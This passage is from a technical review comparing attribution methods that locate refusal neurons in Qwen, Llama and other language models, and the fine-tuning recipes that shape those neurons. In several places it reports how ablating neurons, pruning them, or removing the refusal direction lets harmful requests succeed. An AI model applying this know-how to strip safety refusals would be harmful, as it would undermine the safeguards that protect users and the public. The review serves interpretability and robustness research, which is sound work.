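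The Llama results are consistent with this interpretation. The best gradient method beats perturbation probing on both Llama models, by 13 to 16 percentage points with 50 neurons and by 14 to 22 with 10.

With 50 neurons, perturbation probing clearly wins on only one of the four Qwen models, Qwen3-4B. IG wins by 6.1 points on both Qwen2.5 models, and on Qwen3.5-2B all four methods are within 2.4 points of each other. With 10 neurons, perturbation probing wins on two of the four models, but its lead on one of them, Qwen2.5-14B, is only 2.2 points.

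Whether perturbation probing wins depends largely on which gradient method it is compared with. With 50 neurons, it beats gradient times activation on three Qwen models, roughly ties with it on the fourth, and loses to it on both Llama models. This is almost exactly the split that Liu and colleagues describe. The split no longer holds when integrated gradients (IG) is included in the comparison, although IG needs about 20 times as many passes through the model.

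There is still a weaker pattern by model family. Compared with the best gradient method, perturbation probing does better on every Qwen model than on either Llama model, as measured by the difference between the two methods' drops. This holds with 10 neurons and with 50. If family made no difference, the two Llama models would rank last by chance about one time in 15. This suggests that family matters, but it can't show that the fine-tuning recipe is responsible.

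Indirect paths could explain the pattern just as well. Perturbation probing leaves them out, and they seem to matter more in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-4B. That difference could come from the fine-tuning recipe, the architecture, or pretraining.

### How far to trust the margins

Perturbation probing's largest win is in Qwen3-4B, with a 56.2% drop from ten neurons, but the drop on held-out prompts is only 1.8%. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller differences between their 50-neuron results to sensitivity to the prompts, but they do not discuss this larger difference.

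The 56.2% figure is plausible for prompts like those used to find the neurons. On those prompts, the average effect per ablated neuron peaked at 7.0%, so ten neurons could lower the gap by as much as 70%. Liu and colleagues did not test the gradient methods' top ten neurons on the held-out prompts, where each method would need only a small effect to beat 1.8%.

The results for 50 neurons also vary between experiments. For Llama-3.2-3B, Liu and colleagues report a drop of 33.7% in the method comparison, 39% in a comparison of model families and 47% in a test of additivity. That range is nearly as wide as IG's lead over perturbation probing on this model. Some of the variation probably comes from different prompts and different versions of the refusal gap. These would affect all four methods in a single comparison, so the margins between methods may be steadier than the individual figures.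 Still, the method comparison has no error bars, so it seems sensible to treat leads of a few points as ties.

The ten-neuron rankings also seem to mix neurons that support refusal with neurons that oppose it. On both Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, three of the four methods picked ten neurons whose removal made refusal stronger. On Qwen3.5-2B, the plain gradient went from the worst method with 10 neurons (+31.6%) to nominally the best with 50 (−31.6%). Ranking neurons with the sign of their attribution scores kept might change which method wins on these models, and an analyst could do this with any of the four methods.

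### What the comparison favours and what it leaves out

Liu and colleagues test every list by setting the neurons' contributions to zero. Gradient times activation estimates the effect of this, as does IG if its baseline is zero. Perturbation probing instead estimates the effect of switching to a scrambled prompt, so the test somewhat favors the gradient methods.

The methods also differ in two ways at once, in the number of prompts they use and in the paths they count, which gives four possible combinations:

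| | Direct path only | All paths |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | Coupling × activation | Gradient × activation |
| Two prompts | Perturbation probing | Attribution patching |

Of these, Liu and colleagues tested only perturbation probing and gradient times activation. Running attribution patching with the same scrambled prompts would help explain the Llama results. If it beat perturbation probing on Llama, the indirect paths would be the likely reason. If it did equally badly, the scrambled prompts would be a more likely cause.

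A large drop in the refusal gap can also come from general damage to the model. Liu and colleagues argue that gradient methods pick neurons that matter for any task, but they do not report how ablating each method's neurons affected the model's performance on ordinary text. Such damage could explain some of the gradient methods' wins, or the criticism could be wrong. Measuring perplexity on ordinary text after each ablation would help distinguish these possibilities.

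### What the developers' reports say about the recipes

Qwen and Llama models differ in pretraining data, architecture and tokeniser as well as fine-tuning, and the six models range from 2 to 14 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes pretraining data with far more English than other languages, whereas Liu and colleagues describe the Qwen models as bilingual in English and Chinese. The tokeniser matters because perturbation probing scrambles words to change their tokens, and the same scrambling may obscure a harmful word more for one model than for another. Isolating the recipe's effect requires fine-tuning the same base model in different ways, as Nguyen and colleagues did.

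"RLHF recipe" is also a loose description of how these models learned to refuse. The developers' reports describe three quite different procedures.

**Qwen2.5** was fine-tuned in three stages, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). Alibaba began with SFT on more than a million examples. It then used DPO on about 150,000 pairs of answers, each pairing one that had passed a quality check with one that had failed. These pairs covered mathematics, coding, instruction-following and logical reasoning, so this stage was not aimed at refusal. The last stage was online reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, in this case eight. The six criteria behind the reward model included harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. Someone who knew only that Alibaba had used DPO might therefore look for the origin of refusal in the wrong stage.

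**Qwen3** has one recipe for the largest models and another for the small ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes four stages for the flagship models:

1. SFT on long chains of reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. More SFT, which teaches the model to answer either with or without visible reasoning.
4. General reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task.

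The last stage includes a reward model trained on human preferences. The report describes the stage's aims as helpfulness, engagement and style, and does not list safety among the capabilities it targets.

Alibaba distilled the small dense models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) from larger teachers instead of putting them through these stages. Each student first trained on answers generated by the teachers. It then generated its own answers, and training adjusted its logits to match a teacher's. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage recipe.

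Qwen3-4B, the only model on which perturbation probing clearly wins, therefore did not go through RLHF itself. It could have inherited refusals that its teacher learned partly from human preferences, so RLHF may still be involved indirectly. Claims that RLHF concentrates refusal in 50 of this model's neurons should specify that any effect of RLHF was indirect.

**Llama 3** was trained with SFT and DPO over several rounds. Meta had the model write several answers to a prompt, used a reward model to choose the best, and added those to the SFT data before applying DPO. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that Meta also explored PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm common in RLHF, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better. Human preferences also shaped these models, but they had no final stage of online reinforcement learning like Qwen2.5's.

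These reports cover four of the six models in the comparison:

| Model | Documented fine-tuning | Best method with 50 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | Not covered | Near tie |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | Perturbation probing |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT, DPO, then GRPO | IG |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SFT, DPO, then GRPO | IG |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Not covered; the model came out after the report | IG |
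| Llama-3.1-8B | Reward-model selection, SFT and DPO in rounds | IG |

If the fine-tuning recipe does determine which method wins, the results for 50 neurons suggest grouping the models by whether they were distilled or trained directly on preferences, rather than by whether they are Qwen or Llama. IG wins on all three models whose documented recipes use preference training directly, and perturbation probing wins on the distilled one. This grouping fits the table better than the claim that perturbation probing wins on Qwen, but it is only a guess because it rests on a single distilled model, which also differs from the others in size and pretraining. The pattern doesn't hold with 10 neurons, because different methods win on the two Qwen2.5 models even though they share a recipe.

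### The FFN/Skip ratio

Liu and colleagues also looked for a quick measurement that would show in advance whether ablating neurons will affect refusal. Their FFN/Skip ratio compares what the last feed-forward layer adds to the refusal score with what the residual stream already carries:

$$\text{FFN/Skip}=\frac{|d_F\cdot m|}{|d_F\cdot h^{(L-1)}|}$$

Here $m$ is the vector that the last feed-forward layer adds, $h^{(L-1)}$ is the residual stream entering the last layer, and $d_F$ is the direction along which refusal openings become more likely relative to compliance openings. "Skip" refers to the skip connection, which carries the stream past each layer unchanged. If the stream enters with 6 units along $d_F$ and the feed-forward layer adds 3, the ratio is 0.5.

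The ratio takes one forward pass to compute, but it is easy to misread. The absolute values remove the sign, so a last layer that subtracts 3 units also gets 0.5. A small denominator can make the ratio high. If opposing contributions in earlier layers leave only 0.5 units in the stream, an addition of 3 gives a ratio of 6, even though the last layer's contribution is not unusual. Neurons in all earlier layers count towards the denominator, including many of the 50 refusal neurons in Qwen3-4B.

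In that model, the ratio was 0.57 for refusal and 0.20 for choosing whether to answer in English or Chinese. Ablating the refusal neurons had a large effect, but ablating up to 200 language neurons had none. Across 13 models from four families, Liu and colleagues report that the ratio accounts for 81% of the variation in how far ablation lowers the refusal gap ($R^2=0.81$). They report that ablation can change behaviour with a ratio above 0.3 but not below 0.2, and describe these cut-offs as boundaries observed in these data.

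It is unclear which version of the ratio produced the 81%. Liu and colleagues' formula contains only the feed-forward layer, but they later describe the ratio as including signals that attention brings into the last layer. They also report that a version with only the feed-forward layer had an $R^2$ of 0.52.

The relationship is also much weaker in the six-model comparison, where the squared correlation between the ratios and the effect of ablating 50 neurons chosen by perturbation probing is 0.11. Qwen2.5-14B is the main exception, with the lowest ratio of the six (0.23) but a drop of 58%. In the comparison of model families, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B had the same 39% drop, although their ratios were 0.20 and 0.62.

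The ratio does not predict which method wins. It is slightly higher in Llama-3.2-3B than in Qwen3-4B, yet gradient methods win on Llama and perturbation probing wins on Qwen. Liu and colleagues use this example to argue that the ratio and the choice of method are separate questions, but elsewhere in the paper they associate a higher ratio with a larger advantage for perturbation probing. The table supports their argument that the two are separate, since the correlation between the ratio and that advantage across the six models is 0.02 with 50 neurons and −0.05 with 10.

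The published values are not consistent either. Llama-3.1-8B has reported ratios of 0.22, 0.33 and 0.36, which fall on both sides of the 0.3 cut-off. Qwen2.5-7B has a ratio of 1.06 in the method comparison but 6.10 in a list of models used for language experiments. The ratios in that list are not labelled by behaviour, but they seem to be for refusal, because the value for Qwen3-4B is 0.57, which matches its refusal ratio rather than its language ratio of 0.20.

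Liu and colleagues conclude from five Qwen models that the ratio depends mainly on the RLHF recipe and not on model size. Their longer list is hard to reconcile with this:

| Model | FFN/Skip | Recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.03 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.50 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.57 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.08 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.13 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 | Four stages |

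In these models, size seems to matter at least as much as the recipe. Among the five distilled models, the highest ratio is more than 40 times the lowest, even though the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes one distillation procedure for all five (details such as the choice of teacher may have differed). Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have almost the same ratio despite their different recipes.

### LRP and IG trade places

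In their audit, Eswar and colleagues also found that the best method changed with the model. They compared LRP with IG by zeroing weight rows that promote compliance, a different test from the one in the six-model comparison, and they did not include perturbation probing. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each edited model refused, with LRP first and IG second.

| Kind of request | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
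|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 75 / **92** | 80 / **94** | 82 / **84** | **96** / 91 |
| Crime | 69 / **88** | 81 / **98** | **91** / 84 | **97** / 91 |
| Adult content | 41 / **81** | 41 / **77** | 49 / **54** | 88 / **95** |
| Medical | **59** / 52 | 51 / **72** | **74** / 58 | **67** / 66 |
| Legal | 20 / **46** | 33 / **62** | 48 / **54** | 50 / **55** |

IG wins 9 of the 10 cells for the two small Llama models, most by wide margins. Its one loss, on medical requests, is doubtful because LRP reached 59% only by zeroing 15% of all rows, which raised perplexity from 25 to 99. IG zeroed 1% and left perplexity at 27.

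The results for the two larger models are mixed, and several of the differences are small. Each rate comes from 500 prompts, so if we treat the rates as independent, the difference between two rates near 50% has a sampling error of about six points. On Llama-3.1-8B, only LRP's leads on crime and medical requests are clearly larger than sampling error, and the medical lead again required zeroing more rows, 10% compared with 1%. IG's lead on adult content is also weaker than it looks, because Eswar and colleagues had to relax their limit on refusals of harmless prompts to get a usable result.

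Their descriptions of Qwen3-8B are not quite consistent. They write in one place that the two methods split evenly, and in others that LRP leads or wins three of the five kinds of request. LRP does win three, but the medical result, 66.6% against 66.2%, is effectively a tie.

Eswar and colleagues also write that LRP wins "on both axes" on Qwen3-8B. If the axes are refusal of harmful requests and refusal of the matched harmless ones, this is true only for crime. For hate, the model refused 8.4% of the matched harmless prompts after LRP's edit, compared with 1.4% after IG's. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, refusal rose from 60% to 99% after LRP's edit for hate and to 100% after its edit for crime, compared with 94% and 87% for IG. LRP's higher refusal rates on Qwen3-8B may therefore be partly because its edits made the model more cautious about everything.

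Eswar and colleagues explain which method wins by depth and architecture, not by the fine-tuning recipe. They argue that the better method for a given model is the one that assigns relevance to the layers where that model computes refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, 44% of LRP's top rows for hateful requests were in the last third of the layers, while 40% of IG's were in the first third. In Qwen3-8B both methods favoured early layers, and 59% of LRP's top rows were in the first third.

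This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is thin. Eswar and colleagues did not separately measure where each model computes refusal, so their only evidence for the location is which method did better. They also report these layer distributions only for the two larger models, not for the small Llama models on which IG wins most clearly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods concentrate on different depths for hateful requests but differ by only two points in their results.

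Broad architecture can't explain the whole reversal, because much of the change occurs among Llama models. Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differ in size, release, and possibly recipe, and the audit did not vary these separately. Still, model family alone is not a reliable basis for choosing a method, since IG's clear advantage on the small Llama models does not carry over to the larger one.

The best method can also change with the task. In the audit's test of general language ability on the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, LRP was better than IG at finding both the rows the model could do without and the rows it most needed. On the instruction-tuned version, IG was better than LRP at installing refusal for four of the five kinds of request.

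## What the fine-tuning recipe changes inside the model

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models in several ways, which isolated the effect of the recipe much better than the method comparisons could. They ran both a gradient estimate and an exact patching test on the models they trained, though they did not rank neurons. Their study is the closest thing to direct evidence on whether training affects how well gradient estimates work.

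### Nine models from three base models

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B separately with SFT, SFT on reasoning chains, and ORPO. For both kinds of SFT, they used 16,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 4,000 safety prompts from BeaverTails. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning chains. They trained all the weights and kept the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs the same across recipes.

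The recipes led to very different behaviour. The first number in the table is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that here combined direct requests with six kinds of jailbreak. The second is the percentage of harmless XSTest questions that the model refused.

| Model | Base | SFT | Reasoning SFT | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 / 6.0 | 34.3 / 59.6 | 6.7 / 42.8 | 1.2 / 34.4 |
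| Gemma-2-9B | 72.1 / 0.4 | 31.0 / 36.0 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 17.2 | 7.4 / 62.4 | 4.3 / 24.0 | 3.8 / 32.0 |

Qwen's base model already resisted twice as many of the harmful requests as the other two, so it may have had more of a refusal mechanism before fine-tuning, which would leave the recipe less to change.

To find the components behind refusal, the team ran each fine-tuned model on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They copied activations from the harmless run into the harmful one and measured the normalised effect

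$$\Delta=\frac{L_{\text{patched}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}{L_{\text{harmless}}-L_{\text{harmful}}}$$

where $L$ is the logit of the likeliest refusal token minus the logit of the likeliest compliance token. Suppose $L$ is 10 on the harmful prompt and −6 on the harmless one, and patching a component lowers it from 10 to 6. The effect is then $-4/-16=0.25$. A positive value means that the component supports refusal, and a negative value means that it opposes refusal.

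They first patched whole layers and kept the five with the largest effects. Within those layers, they used attribution patching, which relies on gradients, to estimate the effects of the feed-forward (MLP) steps and the attention heads. They then patched the MLPs and the five heads with the highest estimates. A head would not have been patched individually if the gradient underestimated its effect enough to keep it out of the top five.

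### Which components had the largest effects

The last column of this table gives the average rank correlation between the original ranking of components and the rankings from 1,000 random resamples of the prompt pairs. A value of 1 would mean that the order never changed.

| Model | Recipe | Main effects | Rank stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | One head in layer 30 (−0.33) | 0.75 |
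| | Reasoning SFT | Layer 31 MLP (+0.90) | 0.81 |
| | ORPO | Spread over several MLPs | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | 0.45 |
| | Reasoning SFT | Layer 39 MLP (−0.44), layer 37 MLP (+0.25) | 0.93 |
| | ORPO | All components similar (+0.24 to +0.47) | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | MLPs in late layers, supporting refusal | 0.79 |
| | Reasoning SFT | Layer 31 MLP (−0.36) | 0.90 |
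| | ORPO | Layer 32 MLP (+0.48) | 0.87 |

In the Llama results, the fine-tuning recipes changed how much the MLPs supported refusal and how strongly the attention head in layer 30 opposed it. The head's effect weakened from −0.33 under SFT to −0.20 under reasoning SFT and −0.15 under ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues describe these results as a shift from attention heads to MLPs, but this doesn't mean that refusal itself moved out of an attention head, since the head in layer 30 opposes refusal.

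In Llama-3.1-8B after reasoning SFT, replacing the output of the last MLP (layer 31) with its output from the harmless run removed 90% of the difference between the two prompts. Perturbation probing and attribution patching give nearly the same scores in the last layer, so the choice between them may matter less for the reasoning SFT model than for the SFT version, though nobody has tested this yet.

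Qwen depended mostly on MLPs under all three recipes. Even under ORPO, its most influential head had an effect of only +0.19, compared with +0.48 for the layer 32 MLP. However, the most influential MLP promoted refusal under SFT and ORPO but suppressed it after reasoning SFT.

Gemma is the clearest example of how training can affect localisation. With the same base model, the ranking of components was very repeatable after reasoning SFT (0.93) but unreliable after ORPO (0.39). When components have similar effects, a small change in the prompts can reorder them, so two attribution methods could disagree about the top components without either being badly wrong.

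Nguyen and colleagues call the pattern in Gemma under SFT and ORPO redundant, but it looks more like a chain, in which disrupting any one component does a lot of damage. If other components could take over, patching one should change little, yet each of these components accounted for at least 24% of the difference. Ten effects of that size would add up to at least 240%, well over the whole difference.

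The recipe also changed the refusal direction. In all three models, the directions after SFT and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction after reasoning SFT. Part of this difference may come from the kind of text that follows the prompt rather than from how the model refuses, because the reasoning-trained Gemma and Qwen models write out their reasoning before each answer.

The team also tried to increase refusal by adding this direction to the residual stream. In the reasoning-trained Gemma, this cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points when applied in layers where the direction was large, but by only about 5 points in the layers with the largest patching effects. Even an accurate causal test of which layers refusal depends on may therefore not identify the best layers for strengthening it.

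### When the gradient estimate has the wrong sign

Nguyen and colleagues found that attribution patching and activation patching gave opposite signs for many components. A component could appear to support refusal according to the gradient but oppose it when patched, or the other way round. They report several such cases among the MLPs of Gemma and Qwen, and highlight the models with reasoning SFT. They conclude that training had changed how nonlinearly the MLPs interact with refusal.

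This conclusion is plausible, but part of their explanation is wrong. They write that attribution patching shows direct effects but misses indirect ones. In fact, the gradient includes the indirect paths but misses curvature.

Suppose we move an MLP's output a fraction $t$ of the way from its harmful value to its harmless one, and the refusal score changes by

$$\Delta L(t)=-2t+5t^2$$

The slope at the start is −2, so attribution patching predicts that a full replacement ($t=1$) will lower the score by 2. The full replacement actually raises the score by 3. The gradient therefore suggests that the MLP supports refusal, while the exact test suggests that the MLP opposes it.

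If a neuron accounts for 1% of this movement, patching it alone changes the score by $-0.02+0.0005=-0.0195$, almost exactly the gradient estimate. Estimates for individual neurons can therefore be accurate even when the estimate for their whole layer has the wrong sign. The sign errors are a good reason to distrust gradient estimates for whole MLPs in these models, but a much weaker reason to distrust rankings of neurons.

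Other details of the measurement could add to the disagreement. Patching a component can change which refusal or compliance token is most likely, and a gradient can't capture that change. Gemma's additional normalisation is another source of nonlinearity.

The sign convention may also be a problem. In the earlier example, patching lowered $L$ by 4 and gave a normalised effect of +0.25. A perfect attribution estimate, computed with the formula that Nguyen and colleagues print, would be −4. The two numbers describe the same effect but have opposite signs, because only the normalised effect has been divided by the negative difference between the prompts. Anyone reusing the results should check how the code handles this. However, a mismatched convention would reverse the sign of every component's estimate, so it could not by itself produce a mixture of agreements and disagreements.

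The study is therefore some evidence that the recipe affects how well gradients work. A stronger test would compare estimated and exact effects for the same sample of individual neurons in all nine models.

### How well the comparison isolates the recipe

The two kinds of SFT are the best-matched pair because they used the same prompts. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so Nguyen and colleagues built a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it, apparently all from BeaverTails. With the same batch size and three passes through the data, this gives about 260 updates, compared with about 470 for SFT. The ORPO models also probably saw more safety examples, and either difference could have affected the results.

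For Qwen, the team turned thinking mode on for reasoning SFT and off for the other two recipes, so reasoning SFT differs from them in answer format as well as training objective.

Resampling the prompts also leaves out some variation. When the team ran the same Gemma ORPO model twice with the same settings, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. They also used a fixed random seed for training, so the results don't show how much two training runs with the same recipe would differ.

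The models also refused at very different rates. On Llama, 34.3% of harmful requests succeeded after SFT and 1.2% after ORPO. Some of the internal differences could therefore reflect how well each recipe taught refusal rather than how its objective organises refusal inside the model.

Recipes can also change the form of a refusal. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, applied SFT and three preference-based methods, including DPO and ORPO, to models that answer questions about images. Training made the models decline more of the questions that couldn't be answered from the image. But some answers combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. A score based only on the opening words could count these as full refusals.

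Nguyen and colleagues left out online reinforcement learning because the model would generate its own training data, making it impossible to match the data across recipes. That was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study can't directly test Liu and colleagues' claim that the RLHF recipe determines which attribution method works best.

### The same behaviour can be easier or harder to interpret

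Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, dealt with the problem of unequal behaviour. A model organism is a model that researchers train to show a known behaviour so they can test interpretability tools on it. The behaviours in this study were harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any conversation about the military.

The team trained each quirk into two models of about 1 billion parameters using seven methods, including SFT on example conversations, SFT on documents describing the quirk, and DPO. In the most realistic version, they added the quirk to the preference data that the OLMo developers had used for their own DPO stage. They adjusted the training so that the quirk appeared about equally often in every version. On held-out prompts, the quirk's frequency in nearly all versions was within six percentage points of its frequency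 in the reference version.

Four interpretability tools still gave very different results for different versions. The tools included an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream. The ranking of the training methods changed from quirk to quirk and often between the two base models. Retraining one quirk with the data in a different order changed the results very little, which makes it somewhat less likely that the differences between Nguyen and colleagues' recipes came from chance variation in training.

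Distillation had the largest effect. The activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in students trained on those models' output. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%.

This need not conflict with the success of perturbation probing in Qwen3-4B, a distilled model in which it worked unusually well, because the tasks are very different. An activation oracle has to identify an unknown quirk from activations on unrelated text, whereas perturbation probing starts from a known behaviour and prompts that trigger it. The students in the experiment also had a different architecture from their teachers. The results show that distillation can keep some tools from detecting a behaviour, but not that it spreads the behaviour over more neurons.

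The effect of training also depended on whether a tool compared the model with its original version. For a quirk that made models favour Italian food, activation oracles did about equally well on every version when they were given only the finished model, but their accuracy varied widely when they were given the difference from the original. Gradient methods and perturbation probing use only the finished model, so some of this variation may not apply to them. This remains an open question because none of the four tools in the study ranks neurons.

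Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest that side effects of training explain part of the variation. They took 80 released models that other researchers had trained with SFT to follow a hidden rule, and retrained them with DPO. The SFT models had kept only 85.7% of the original model's chat quality score, and they scored 46.7% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. DPO restored much of what they had lost.

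The logit lens became better at revealing the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities recovered most. Wang and colleagues similarly found that, across 19 of the quirk models, the logit lens worked better in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). These are correlations, and the 19 models cover only three quirks. But perturbation probing, like the logit lens, reads outputs through the unembedding matrix. If training damage makes that reading less reliable, perturbation probing could become less accurate even if the model still produces refusal in the same place.

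### Large weight changes and decisive weight changes

Another way to study a recipe is to look at which weights it changed. Two studies that did this seem to disagree about whether the important changes are in attention or in the MLPs.

Liu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Every weight change above their threshold was in attention, and none of the 50 neurons they had identified was among the changed parameters. They conclude that these neurons already existed in the base model and that fine-tuning changed attention so that it sent the refusal signal through them.

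The lack of overlap adds nothing to the first result, because if no MLP weight passed the threshold, none of the 50 neurons could have been on the list of changed parameters. The result also depends on the threshold, since many changes too small to pass it can have a large combined effect. Suppose a neuron reads the residual stream through 4,000 weights, each weight changes by 0.001, and each weight's input has size 1 and the same sign as the change. The neuron's total input then changes by 4, but a threshold of 0.002 would miss every change.

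Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, tested the effect of the changes instead of their size. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and the other on Llama. The models in each pair had the same architecture, but only one had safety training. They copied either all the MLP weights or all the attention weights from the safety-trained model into the other. The test prompts were ones that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. The table shows how many of 30 such prompts the combined model refused.

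| Prompt set | Qwen pair, MLP | Qwen pair, attention | Llama pair, MLP | Llama pair, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 19 | 5 | 21 | 5 |
| SGXSTest | 17 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AdvBench | 27 | 10 | 17 | 0 |

The new MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the new attention weights in every comparison. On a larger set of 100 prompts for the Qwen pair, they produced 61 refusals, compared with 8 for the attention weights. The model with the new MLP weights also needlessly refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the model with the new attention weights.

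This is good evidence that the MLP changes mattered for refusal, but it doesn't rule out a role for attention. The safety-trained model refused all 100 harmful prompts by design, while the two transplants between them produced refusals on at most 69. For at least 31 prompts, refusal required a combination of changes that neither transplant contained. MLPs also hold most of the weights in these models, so the MLP transplant replaced much more of the network.

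Zong and colleagues also transplanted the MLP weights in blocks of four layers. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches for the most useful block, which they interpret as a sign that refusal is concentrated in the middle of the network. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests. On the larger set, layers 8–11 produced 13 refusals, but layers 20–23 produced 11. In the Llama pair, no single block produced more than two refusals. On SGXSTest, none produced any, so a tie-break that counted other safe answers decided which block came first.

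The effects of the blocks did not simply add, either. On the larger set, copying six of the seven blocks gave 64 refusals, and adding the last one reduced this to 61. Some of these drops may be due to chance. The search picks the best-scoring block at each step and reports the score on the same prompts, so the early results are likely to be slightly too high. At the last step only one block is left, so selection does not inflate that score. But the drop on TwinPrompt, from 24 refusals out of 30 to 19, is harder to attribute to chance.

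Several differences could reconcile the transplant results with the Qwen2.5-7B comparison:

- **What the studies measured.** Liu and colleagues looked for large changes, whatever those changes did. Zong and colleagues looked for changes that transferred refusal, whatever their size. Nguyen and colleagues cite 2024 work by Jain and colleagues that found only minimal MLP changes after safety training, so small but decisive changes are a real possibility.
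- **The recipe.** Most of Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning had nothing to do with refusal, so the large attention changes could come from learning to follow instructions or solve mathematical problems. The safety-trained model in Zong and colleagues' Qwen pair had about 15,000 safety examples, so more of the difference within that pair should concern refusal.
- **Where a change takes effect.** A changed weight in a middle layer can affect neurons in a late layer whose own weights never changed. Refusal can therefore depend on weights in layers 8–11 and still reach the output through neurons near the end.

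Transplanting the MLP and attention weights of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B into its base version would test these explanations directly. For now, neither result justifies searching only among neurons with large weight changes, because a neuron can help cause refusal even if its weights didn't change.

### What DPO does to individual neurons

Researchers studying DPO and toxicity have also asked whether fine-tuning makes a few large changes or many small ones. In 2024, Lee and colleagues proposed that DPO makes a model less toxic by reducing the activations of a small number of "toxic neurons" in the MLP layers. This explanation was appealing because it connected a change in behaviour to a few neurons with an obvious function.

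Yang and colleagues tested the explanation in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and found it incomplete. Most of DPO's effect came from outside the neurons chosen by what their output vectors seem to mean.

Chen and colleagues had more success with the neurons whose activations DPO had changed most, but they needed 20,000 of them. The two results are compatible if DPO makes small changes to many neurons. A list of 50 refusal neurons could then help explain the opening words of an answer but miss most of what DPO changed in the model. Avoiding toxic text is a different task from refusing a request, so the toxicity results may not apply to refusal.

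### Training that spreads refusal over more neurons

If ordinary training makes refusal depend on a small set of neurons, a different recipe might prevent this. In August 2026, Xie and colleagues tried a method they call distributed safety alignment. While retraining the model to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones, they kept the 8,000 neurons that ranked highest for refusal switched off. They also switched off a random 15% of the remaining activations at each step, so that the model could not come to depend on another small set. After training, they switched all the neurons back on.

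To test the result, Xie and colleagues removed important safety neurons and counted how many of 313 harmful requests then succeeded. The table gives the counts for their strongest pruning test.

| Model | Original | Standard RLHF safety training | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 245 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 255 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 22 | 7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 273 | 128 | 3 |

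The pruned Qwen2.5-7B still answered all the harmless requests in a separate test, and its scores on two tests of general ability hardly changed, so it did not pass by refusing everything or producing nonsense. The middle column also shows that a recipe's effect depends heavily on the model. Standard safety training made refusal far more resistant to pruning in Llama-3.2-3B but only slightly more resistant in Qwen2.5-7B.

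Deliberately switching off neurons explains only part of the improvement, most of which seems to come from the additional safety training itself. Xie and colleagues also trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B with plain SFT or with only one of the two kinds of disruption. After pruning, 21 to 38 harmful requests succeeded against these versions, compared with 9 for the full method and 279 for the original model. The disruption still reduced the remaining failures by more than half.

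Refusal in the retrained Qwen2.5-7B persisted through two rounds of pruning, and after each round a different set of neurons became the most important. This resembles the backup behaviour of attention heads. A single search of the intact model could therefore miss many of the neurons behind refusal, so an analyst would have to search in rounds, as Li and colleagues did with vision-language models.

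Spreading refusal across more neurons also makes it harder to compare attribution methods. Suppose a model has a refusal gap of 16 logits, and 10 of these come from 50 neurons that contribute 0.2 each. Ablating the top 50 neurons in a perfect ranking would lower the gap by 63%. If the 10 logits instead came from 5,000 neurons that contribute 0.002 each, ablating the top 50 would lower the gap by only 0.6%. The ranking could be just as accurate, but the method would appear to fail the usual test.

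Retraining barely protected Qwen2.5-7B when Xie and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the residual stream: 289 of the 313 harmful requests succeeded, compared with 299 in the original model. Retraining helped Llama-3.2-3B much more, reducing the number of successful requests from 133 to 17. In the Qwen model, training seems to have increased the number of neurons that contribute to refusal but left them dependent on the same direction. An analyst could therefore still find a single point of failure in that model's residual stream, even if no short list of neurons had much effect.

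## Choosing a method for a given model

No attribution method has found the most effective neurons on every model, so an auditor can't choose one from the model's name alone. It is safer to run two methods, ablate the neurons each selects, and choose between the methods by the measured effects. Liu and colleagues report that ranking and basic validation take under ten minutes on one GPU for a 4-billion-parameter model. Most of the work is in preparation and checks.

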